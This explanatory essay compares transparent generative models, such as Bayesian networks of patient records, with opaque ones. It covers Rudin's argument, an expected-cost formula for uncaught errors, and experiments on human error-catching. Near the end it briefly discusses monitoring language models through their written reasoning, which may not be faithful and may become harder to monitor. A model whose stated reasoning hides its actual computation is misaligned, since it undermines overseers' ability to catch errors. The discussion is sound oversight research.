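# Simple, Transparent Generative Models and When Costly Errors Justify Them

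## What a generative model is and what makes one transparent

A generative model is a model of how data arise. A computer can use one to produce new data that resemble the originals or to calculate how probable given data are, and many generative models allow both. The best known today are the large language models behind chatbots, but statisticians were building generative models decades earlier, most of them far smaller. A model is transparent if people can read and check its own variables and computation, or a stated part of them. People cannot follow the computation of an opaque model, often called a black box, even with full access to it. Transparent generative models have been used in nuclear-test monitoring, forensic DNA analysis and the production of artificial patient records. The usual argument for them is that where an uncaught error would do great harm, the ability to check a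 model can justify some loss of performance.

A classifier takes in a patient's age and prescriptions (x) and returns a label (y), such as "diabetic". The direct way to build one is to model only p(y|x), the probability of the label given the inputs. Statisticians call this the discriminative approach. A generative model represents the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of every combination of inputs and label. It can classify patients too, using Bayes' rule to get p(y|x) from the joint distribution, and it can also generate records of made-up patients.

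*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compares naive Bayes, a simple generative model, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Given unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes and usually fewer. But naive Bayes can get close to the lowest error rate it can reach with far fewer examples. Under certain conditions (roughly, that most of the inputs carry information about the label), the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number logistic regression needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs. So the generative model can be the better classifier when data are scarce.

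### A three-variable network of patient records

A Bayesian network is a generative model that a person can draw. *Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (2026) defines it as a graph of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop, plus a table of each variable's probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the entries that match a record, one from each table, gives the record's probability.

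Take records with three fields: age group, type 2 diabetes, and whether the patient takes a diabetes drug. One arrow runs from age to diabetes and another from diabetes to drug, so

p(age, diabetes, drug) = p(age) × p(diabetes | age) × p(drug | diabetes).

The numbers here are fictional, and one of them is wrong.

| Variable | Given | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | (no parent) | 65 or over | 0.20 |
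| Diabetes | under 65 | yes | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 65 or over | yes | 0.20 |
| Drug | no diabetes | yes | 0.10 |
| Drug | diabetes | yes | 0.70 |

To generate a record, a program follows the arrows and draws a random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Suppose the draws are 0.13, 0.11 and 0.42. The draw for age, 0.13, is below 0.20, so the patient is 65 or over. The program then goes to the diabetes row for that age group, and since 0.11 is below 0.20, the patient has diabetes. The last draw, 0.42, is below 0.70, so the patient takes the drug. The probability of this record is 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.028, so about 2,800 of every 100,000 generated records will have these same values.

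A doctor reading the table would probably stop at the fourth row, which puts one in ten people without diabetes on a diabetes drug. The consequences are easy to work out. Of the generated patients, 8% have diabetes (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.20), so 100,000 records would include 5,600 diabetics on the drug and 9,200 people on it who do not have the disease. If the entry should be 0.01 and someone misplaced the decimal point, correcting that number reduces the 9,200 to 920 and leaves the ages, the rate of diabetes and the treatment of diabetics unchanged.

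The error also distorts what the network implies about a particular patient. The prior, which is the model's probability of diabetes before the patient's prescription is taken into account, is 8%. With the wrong entry, a diabetic is 0.70 / 0.10 = 7 times as likely as a non-diabetic to take the drug, and this likelihood ratio raises the probability of diabetes for a patient on the drug to 38%. With the right entry, the ratio is 70 and the probability is 86%.

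Reading the tables catches only errors that clash with something the reader already knows. If the entry had been 0.015, no doctor would have questioned it, and only a comparison with real records would have exposed the error.

The same kind of check works on real networks. In *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an algorithm to learn Bayesian networks from British general-practice records, then examined each link. Most links were already well known in medicine, such as the one between age and type 2 diabetes. They were surprised by a link between a patient's region and impotence, and suggested that regional differences in smoking might explain it. They could delete links they knew to be false or add true ones that the algorithm had missed.

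Tables stay manageable only while each variable has few parents. *Inference in Graded Bayesian Networks* (2019) gives an example with 24 yes-or-no variables. Listing the probability of every combination would take 16,777,216 entries, but the network needs 95. None of its variables has more than four parents. A yes-or-no variable with ten such parents would need a table of 1,024 rows. Experts often fill in medical tables by hand, and *Knowledge representation and diagnostic inference using Bayesian networks in the medical discourse* (2019) warns that this can be impossible when a variable has many parents.

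### Why nobody can read a large language model this way

A large language model also multiplies conditional probabilities. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, which is called next-token prediction. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. To generate text, a program draws a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training consists mostly of adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text get higher probabilities.

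Formally, this is a Bayesian network in which every earlier token is a parent of every later one. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability table for the eleventh token alone would have about 10^47 rows. No one could fill it in, so a neural network computes each row when a program needs it, using the same weights for all rows.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer. Each token starts as a list of numbers looked up in a table. Each layer then adds to the values in that list. Within a layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms each position separately. The last layer's output determines the probability of each possible next token.

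A doctor could judge whether the faulty 0.10 in the patient network was reasonable, and correcting it left the other tables unchanged. A single weight in this machinery has no comparable meaning by itself, because ordinary training sets billions of weights jointly to lower the prediction error and includes nothing that would give each one a meaning. The same weight contributes to predictions about tax law, French verbs and cake recipes, so changing it to improve one may damage the others. Examining neurons instead of weights is of limited help. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Many developers publish all their models' weights, but the models are still opaque.

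### Three properties that go by one name

People call a model transparent on account of at least three different properties, and the patient network happens to have all of them.

The model has readable parameters, such as 0.70, the share of diabetics who take the drug. Its output also splits exactly into named factors. For example, 0.028 is the product of an age factor, a disease factor and a treatment factor. Outsiders can test the model's assumptions against real records. It has no arrow from age to drug, which means it assumes that diabetics over and under 65 are equally likely to take the drug. That assumption would fail in a hospital that treats its older patients differently.

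Other models have some of these properties without the others. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the Backpack, a language model that stores several fixed "sense vectors" for each word and computes its output from a weighted sum of them. Each sense's contribution can therefore be separated exactly. But an attention mechanism sets the weights, so a reader can see how much each sense counted without seeing why. An ordinary transformer also adds up the outputs of its parts, aside from some rescaling steps, but knowing that a contribution came from "head 4 of layer 17" doesn't give a reader a reason for the output.

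A person can read a model's parameters correctly and still draw the wrong lesson from them. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

A statistical program can rest on a page of published, testable assumptions and still reach its answer through millions of random draws that nobody could repeat by hand. A company can also keep a simple formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts both secret models and those too complicated for a person to comprehend as black boxes. Publishing a model would end the secrecy but wouldn't help people follow one that is too complicated. Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to state which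 definition they mean, which seems a reasonable minimum.

Small models seem transparent because of what Lipton calls simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limited the depth of its decision trees to preserve simulatability. A model made of simple parts can still lack it, since, as *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) notes, nobody can work through a very large number of simple rules in their head. Lipton adds that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs.

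A model small enough to fit on a sheet of paper can still be unreadable. If its inputs are columns with no stated meaning, or complicated formulas computed from other columns, a reader can repeat the arithmetic without learning anything about patients.

*Infini-gram* (2024), a language model built on a trillion tokens of text, is at the other extreme. It is an n-gram model, an old type that predicts by finding where the preceding words occur in the text and counting what followed them. Anyone can check a single prediction by looking up the passages behind it, even though no one could read the whole text. Lipton makes a similar distinction for decision trees, which may be enormous even when the path to any one answer is short.

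### Transparency by design and explanation after the fact

All the transparent models so far are transparent by design, because their builders chose a form that people could read. The alternative is post hoc explanation, which means training an opaque model and then using a separate method to explain its output. One common method varies the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, the saliency map, highlights the parts of an image that would change the output most if altered.

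Gao and colleagues offer a usable test for whether a model is transparent by design. Such a model uses its readable parts to compute its output, so changing them changes the output. The patient network passes because correcting the 0.10 changed the records. A saliency map fails because the network would return the same label even if the entire map were changed.

People want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the output. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the original model and make the original unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending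 on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race could reproduce the scores of a formula that doesn't. Whatever COMPAS computes, she is right that matching a model's outputs does not show how the model computes them.

Her argument is strongest against stand-ins of this kind. Other researchers alter a component inside the network itself and measure how the output changes. Gao and colleagues grant that this gives more faithful results locally, but the findings are so fine-grained that they are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. A chatbot's justification of its own answer is even weaker evidence, because it is also generated text and can be plausible without being faithful.

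Post hoc methods have the large advantage of leaving the opaque model's performance untouched. Lipton remarks that post hoc explanations are also the only kind human experts give. Building transparency into a language model usually reduces its performance. Designs tried so far include concept bottlenecks, which force predictions through a layer of human-named concepts, and sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero. According to Gao and colleagues, most such designs have been evaluated only at small or moderate scale, and the field has no agreed way to measure how interpretable the results are. The number of zero weights is easy to count, but a network with few connections may still have units that mean nothing to a person.

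### Measuring performance

A transparent model's performance loss is how much worse it does than the best opaque alternative in accuracy, fluency, coverage or computing efficiency. How to measure this loss depends on the model's task.

The standard measure for models that assign probabilities is prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what occurred, averaged over data it was not trained on. If the model gave the next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is one bit, and at 0.25 it is two bits. The sampled patient record, with a probability of 0.028, would have a loss of about 5.2 bits. A lower loss is better if both models are tested on the same data. Users of a chatbot care more about whether its answers are right, so developers also report benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right.

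Evaluating a monitoring system requires counting both the real events it fails to report and its false alarms. The first count means little on its own, because a system that reported every tremor as an explosion would miss no explosions.

How closely synthetic records resemble real ones depends on what one compares. Tucker and colleagues found that agreement between the two fell as they compared larger combinations of columns. Resemblance also cannot be the only criterion, because an exact copy of the real records would score perfectly and expose every patient in them. *Large language models and synthetic health data* therefore lists three criteria: realism, usefulness for prediction tasks, and privacy.

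A generative adversarial network, a popular opaque method for synthetic data, trains one neural network to produce fake records and another to tell them from real ones. It ordinarily gives no probability for any record, so researchers cannot compare its prediction loss with that of a Bayesian network and have to compare the records the two models produce instead.

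## When costly errors justify a weaker but transparent model

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for transparent models in high-stakes decisions. She claims that courts, hospitals and banks usually get no extra accuracy from opaque models, so most of her argument does not depend on accepting a weaker model.

Rudin limits the claim mainly to data that come as a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. Once analysts properly prepare such data, a neural network often does no better than a short list of rules. COMPAS, the secret score for predicting rearrest, takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone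 with more than three priors. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, its rates of correct and incorrect predictions are similar to those of COMPAS.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered a transparent model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the transparent models and the black boxes performed equally well.

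Readable models can even end up more accurate, because people who can read a model can find mistakes in its data. Rudin learned this while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains by reading the models to find problems in the data and then fixing them.

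Opaque models are also easier to misuse. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves. A judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not know this, and can't tell how much to adjust for it. Long forms also cause errors. If people filling in a 130-item form get 1% of the items wrong, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

Rudin doesn't think adding an explanation fixes this. A stand-in model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and nobody knows which. In another of her examples, the saliency maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether the proposed label is "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

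She discusses costly errors when she considers the expense of building a transparent model, which requires experts who know the field and often a difficult computer search. She argues that when the stakes are high, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. But the company that pays the analysts often doesn't suffer from the flaw. A prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error in a score, while the firm that sold the score loses nothing.

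For this reason Rudin proposes regulation, possibly a rule that bans black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder rule would make anyone who introduces a black box report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. Neither rule would force anyone to use a less accurate model. She allows that some high-stakes task may need a black box, but says she has never come across such a task.

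### Rashomon sets

Rudin's explanation for the missing accuracy gap starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which characters give four conflicting accounts of a crime.

Suppose the best known model for a hospital's data is wrong about 20% of patients. The Rashomon set might be every model that is wrong about no more than 21%. If thousands of very different models qualify, there is a good chance that at least one is short enough to read.

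Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, formalized this intuition. They measured the size of the Rashomon set and gave conditions under which it must contain simpler models, so that analysts could know one exists before looking for it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, explains the main step. It assumes that every complicated function has a simple function that makes nearly the same predictions. If we pick as many well-separated functions from the Rashomon set as possible, each has a simple function close by, and no two can share the same one because they are too far apart. So a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models.

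In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that noise makes these sets large. An outcome is noisy if the inputs don't fully determine it, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, which pushes analysts towards simpler families of models. Within those families, a larger share of the models look about equally good.

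*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the same data as a rough test. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a readable model is probably worth searching for.

Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), disagreed. He had found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception. Rudin replies that Breiman had compared complex models only with weak simple ones. A linear model has to make risk rise or fall steadily with age, while a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, can let risk fall and then level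 off. Breiman's decision trees relied on shortcuts suited to the computers of 1984, and algorithms can now find better small trees within minutes.

A large Rashomon set also limits what anyone can learn from a readable model. *Can we Agree?* (2023) points out that models with similar predictions may rely on different features. A hospital could choose a readable model that relies on age when an equally good one relies on kidney function. Doctors who read the chosen model would know exactly how it reaches its answers, but they would be wrong to conclude that kidney function doesn't matter.

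### Why the argument weakens for language

Nearly all of Rudin's evidence concerns classifiers. Predicting rearrest, loan default or manhole fires requires one label or probability per row of a table. A generative model has to capture the relations between all the columns, and a model that predicts one column well may still produce implausible records. Transparent models of patient records are at least close to the problems Rudin studied, since their data are also tabular and noisy.

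Simple, transparent models are much further from working for language. Rudin accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language processing, and she attributes this to a lack of noise, since a picture that contains a chair always contains a chair. That explanation works for such pictures but fits text poorly. Many words could follow "the patient was", so next-token prediction is noisy by her own definition. The argument for simple models more likely fails here because it assumes that a simple function can come close to every complicated one. No one has found a readable function that comes close to what a large language model computes.

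Rudin's earlier paper described a way to make part of an opaque network readable. Her colleagues added a layer to image classifiers that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, for example a bird's throat with the throat of a typical clay-coloured sparrow. The network computes the label from these similarity scores. These networks were about as accurate as the originals. Some developers are now trying comparable designs for text, and one company, Guide Labs, claims that the performance loss from its design does not grow with scale. For most language tasks, though, anyone who wants a transparent model today has to decide whether to accept a weaker one.

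### The expected cost of uncaught errors

That decision depends on four quantities. Let e be the error rate, d the share of errors that people catch before they do harm, C the cost of an uncaught error, and r the cost of review per case. The expected cost per case is

e(1 − d)C + r.

In an invented example, an opaque model is wrong in 2% of cases, and reviewers catch 30% of its errors. A transparent model is wrong in 3% of cases, but reviewers can follow its working and catch 70% of its errors. The extra review time costs £20 per case.

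The opaque model leaves an uncaught error in 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4% of cases, and the transparent model in 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9%. The transparent model is therefore cheaper when 0.009C + 20 is less than 0.014C, or when C is above £4,000.

If reviewers catch only 50% of the transparent model's errors, it leaves 1.5% of cases with an uncaught error and loses at every C.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Opaque model | Transparent model, 70% caught | Transparent model, 50% caught |
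|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | £14 | £29 | £35 |
| £4,000 | £56 | £56 | £80 |
| £20,000 | £280 | £200 | £320 |
| £1,000,000 | £14,000 | £9,020 | £15,020 |

The last column shows that high stakes alone do not justify a weaker model. A higher C raises the cost of each uncaught error for both models, so it favours whichever model leaves fewer of them. In this example, the transparent model can be the better choice only if reviewers catch more than about 53% of its errors, in which case high stakes make the £20 worth paying. At lower catch rates, higher stakes make the transparent model a worse choice.

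Rudin's claim about accuracy matters a great deal here because, if the transparent model is also wrong in only 2% of cases, catching 50% of its errors makes it the better choice once C exceeds £5,000. With equal error rates, any catch rate above the opaque model's 30% is enough if C is high enough.

The formula leaves out the correct outputs that reviewers sometimes overturn, which can change the answer. If being able to read the transparent model led reviewers to overturn 1% of its correct outputs, its rate of harmful errors would rise from 0.9% to nearly 1.9%, well above the opaque model's 1.4%. Many uses also need more than a single C, since a missed disease and a false alarm do very different amounts of harm. Finally, the formula treats e as fixed, although the work in New York suggests that a readable model can help its builders reduce e over time.

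The share of errors people catch may also depend on the error rate. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox" in which more accurate chatbots lead users to trust them blindly and check less. The argument is conceptual, but the formula shows when reduced checking could outweigh the gain in accuracy. If a model's error rate falls from 3% to 1.5% while the share caught falls from 70% to 20%, uncaught errors rise from 0.9% to 1.2%. If people caught only 30% to begin with, halving the error rate would reduce uncaught errors even if they stopped checking altogether.

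So the most important number in the comparison is d. It has to come from experiments with the reviewers, because nobody can get it by inspecting a model.

### Transparency for agents and language models

An AI agent takes actions, such as issuing refunds or changing records, as well as writing text. Some of these actions are irreversible, so errors in them must be caught beforehand. For this reason, Yang (2026) argues in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* that post hoc explanation comes too late. He proposes that a model should instead pass through readable checkpoints while it computes its output, and that changing the value at a checkpoint should change everything that depends on it.

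In Yang's example, a customer asks for a refund. The model works through several steps, one of which sets the amount. The company can inspect and correct that amount before the model continues. The steps between such checkpoints can remain opaque.

He does not call for a language model that people can fully interpret, because he thinks this would weaken the model too much. A language model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them slightly. If developers made it keep every feature fully separate, it would lose most of this capacity.

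This compromise is reasonable, but Yang only proposes it and reports no experiment. He says that most existing systems of this type have a small neural component and work on one narrow task. A general version would need a vocabulary of readable concepts as broad as a language model's knowledge. His refund example also overstates the case. An agent has to write down the refund amount before a payment system can act on it, so an ordinary approval step could block a wrong amount without anyone looking inside the model. A checkpoint would be more useful for finding the cause of an error, such as a misread purchase date.

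Rudin assumed that an organisation could choose between a black box and a transparent model. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that this choice no longer exists in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He would keep the language model but use a Bayesian network for the reasoning.

Suppose someone applies for a state benefit by letter. A language model reads the letter and proposes values for the network's variables, such as employment status, income, residency and record of contributions. The network checks whether these values are consistent, and if they are not, the language model rereads the letter. The network then calculates the probabilities relevant to the decision, and a language model puts the result into words. Because experts or officials have fixed the variables, arrows and tables in advance, an applicant who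 is refused can challenge a particular assumption.

The weak point is the translation from the letter into variables, which Leonelli calls the most technically uncertain part of the design. If the language model misreads an income of £1,900 as £19,000, the network will detect the error only if the wrong figure conflicts with something else in the application. Otherwise, it will make a valid calculation from the wrong figure, and the record of that calculation will look sound. The language model that words the result could also misstate it. Like Yang, Leonelli offers a design and a list of open problems, but no measurements yet.

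A more ambitious version of the idea would base the safety of powerful AI on an explicit model of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate theories to explain data and use them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. Neither paper presents a working system. Bengio has since founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue his design.

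The main objection is that a proof about a world model protects people only as far as the model matches the world. Engineers have good equations for the motion of an aircraft, but nobody has equations that good for how a crowd will react to a rumour or what a new molecule will do in the body. A world model small enough to audit might leave out whatever goes wrong, and one detailed enough to include it might be as hard to check as a neural network.

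### The case for putting performance first

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London published the best-known defence of opaque models in medicine. He argued that medicine already depends on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. According to *“Just” accuracy?*, London holds that accuracy established by empirical evidence matters most in a medical AI system. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable AI in context*, he warned that when people put explanations above careful testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted".

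London's best evidence is the harm that convincing explanations have done. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and only clinical trials showed this was false. The same thing could happen with a transparent model. A doctor who checks its tables against current medical beliefs may "correct" an accurate entry where those beliefs are wrong.

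*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this general position the "Validation View". On this view, the more accurate and reliable a tool is, the less it needs to be explainable. The formula partly supports this. In the example above, an opaque model that was wrong in fewer than 0.9% of cases would beat the transparent model even if nobody caught any of its errors.

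But a model can pass a test and still be dangerous. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The most accurate model, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Asthmatics did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away some of its most vulnerable patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust.

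Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have seemed to confirm its mistaken conclusion, since asthmatics there did survive more often. A trial that followed patients after doctors acted on the predictions could have exposed the problem, but patients might have died. So London's rule works only if the tests cover the decision the model is used for, and sometimes reading the model is a cheaper and safer way to find the error.

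Some reasons for transparency have nothing to do with catching errors. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient refused a bed might want to know why even if the decision was right. The formula gives no weight to procedural fairness, so someone who cares about it could reasonably choose a transparent model with a higher expected cost.

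### When a rule requiring simple models is inefficient

London's argument concerns doctors who want good predictions. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, consider a regulator who only partly shares the aims of the company that builds the model. A lender and its regulator both want to predict repayment as accurately as possible, but the regulator also wants similar approval rates for minority and non-minority applicants. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to fully understand.

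The regulator could allow only models simple enough to read in full, which would give her complete control but make the predictions worse. Or she could allow a complex model and set conditions on a simple summary of it, such as how strongly the score depends on a few chosen variables. She would then control only the behavior the summary covers, leaving the rest to the lender.

Let L(x) be the score that the lender would ideally give an applicant with characteristics x, and R(x) the score that the regulator would prefer. Both policies use simple weighted sums, b·s, of a few characteristics s, which may be a different few for each policy. If the two sides want different scores for the same applicants, the complex model with a regulated summary serves the regulator better exactly when

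min E[(L(x) − R(x) − b·s)²] < min E[(R(x) − b·s)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side of the inequality uses the best possible weights b. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's preferred score that a simple model can't express. Requiring simple models is therefore inefficient unless the disagreement is harder to summarise than the ideal score itself.

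The choice of summary also matters. Suppose a company worries that its hiring manager's algorithm treats men and women differently. Most of the algorithm's behaviour may depend on whether applicants have a degree, so a general-purpose explanation would report on degrees. But if women have more gaps in their employment history, the company needs to know how the algorithm treats gaps. Blattner and colleagues call an explanation aimed at the known source of conflict "targeted", and prove that it is the best choice in their setting.

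They tested this on American credit records, using a model with more than 500 variables trained on over 200,000 borrowers. With no regulation, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. A general-purpose explanation constraint cut the difference to 0.9 points, and a targeted one brought it close to zero. In both cases the credit score remained a good predictor of risk. Restricting the lender to a very simple model made the predictions considerably worse and reduced the difference by only 1.0 point.

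This is good evidence against requiring very simple models, but it does not refute Rudin. The simple model was a linear regression on a few variables, and she regards linear models as too simple for most purposes. A generalised additive model might have done much better, as Rudin's results on FICO's credit data suggest. Blattner and colleagues' result also depends on the regulator knowing to look for unequal treatment of minorities, which a targeted explanation can then expose. Such an explanation wouldn't have helped anyone who had no reason to suspect a problem with asthma.

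### What post hoc methods can do now

Much of the appeal of transparent models comes from the weaknesses of post hoc explanation, so better explanations would make these models less attractive. In the invented example, if a better explanation tool raised the share of the opaque model's errors that are caught from 30% to 55%, that model's uncaught error rate would fall to 0.9%, the same as the transparent model's. If the tool added less than £20 to the cost of reviewing each case, the opaque model would be cheaper at every C.

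Such a tool would not have to be perfectly faithful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that explanations that only approximate a black box can still help users understand its behavior and make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Rudin's objection that a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong does not refute this, because an imperfect explanation is still worth having if it makes people recheck the cases that need it, although it could do harm by falsely reassuring them about others.

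In the most advanced methods for explaining language models, researchers train a second network to split the model's internal activity into features that people can name, then trace how those features combined to produce a particular output. Yang grants that these methods have given real insight. But the tools needed are so large that developers can't efficiently run them inside a model in everyday use.

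People may also be able to detect an error inside a model without being able to fix it. Yang cites a 2026 study in which Sanjay Basu and colleagues found a large gap between what a language model represented internally and what it wrote. They tried several post hoc tools that adjust the model's internal activity, but none reliably closed the gap. This would seriously limit automatic error correction. It matters less when a person checks the output, because a reliable warning is enough for a reviewer to stop a case.

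Reading a language model's reasoning is a much cheaper way to monitor it. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or another program can check these steps for signs of trouble. Yang objects that the steps do not faithfully reflect the computation behind them. They can still reveal some errors, but developers cannot count on them to remain as useful as they are now. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. If other developers find the same, this method could catch a smaller share of errors just as companies start to trust their models with higher-stakes decisions.

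## Whether people catch more errors when they can see into a model

A weaker but transparent model is worth using only if its reviewers catch more of its errors. The best-known experiments on checking single predictions showed no such gain. In three of the four, people who could see how a model worked corrected its worst mistakes less than people who couldn't. But experts have found dangerous errors by reading a transparent model before anyone used it.

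### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In each, participants used a model's predictions to help them estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. In the first three experiments, some participants had a model that used only two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. About half saw the model's formula, and the rest saw only its predictions.

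The two-fact formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The model explained 82% of the variation in prices, but it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model prices at $1,516,000, far too much. Anyone who noticed the problem should have given a much lower estimate, so the researchers measured how far each participant's estimate was from the model's price.

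In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more, with the unusual ones last. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing the predictions, so they evidently understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who were given the eight-fact model as a black box, although both groups would have done better, on average, by copying their model's predictions.

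On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations, or roughly $37,000. The effect is small, but it runs counter to the argument that transparency helps people catch errors.

The result was less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-fact model predicted $1.19 million. Seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the prediction, though an unplanned analysis found that people who saw it made worse final estimates. Participants with no model were more accurate than those who had one.

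All four experiments included the three-bathroom apartment. The last column of the table gives the gap in standard deviations, calculated from the test statistics. A positive number means people who saw the formula corrected the price less.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, to match typical American homes | 0.34 |
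| 3 | 999 | People gave their own estimates before they heard of the model | 0.01 |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction | 0.37 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. People reading a formula may pay less attention to the apartment. They may also anchor on a number they have just written down. In the first two experiments, people who understood the formula wrote down its inflated price as their guess and then stayed near it. People with a black box wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed low and anchored on a better number.

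Anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remained in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to information overload. That term is slightly odd here, since the fourth experiment used only the two-fact formula, which has three numbers. Perhaps people checked the arithmetic, found it correct, and felt that they had checked the price. A warning about the layout would counter either problem, so the experiment can't separate them. Overload is more convincing for the eight-fact formula, because people who saw it in the first two experiments were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

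The warning worked about as well with a black box as with a visible formula. A program that flags unusual cases might therefore help reviewers more cheaply than a transparent model would. But the researchers put their warnings on exactly the cases where the model was wrong. A real program would also flag harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones, and reviewers might learn to ignore it.

These experiments tested one simple model, mainly on one kind of mistake. The participants were laypeople who earned a flat $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy. A loan officer or a doctor would have more reason to look carefully.

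### Data scientists and planted errors

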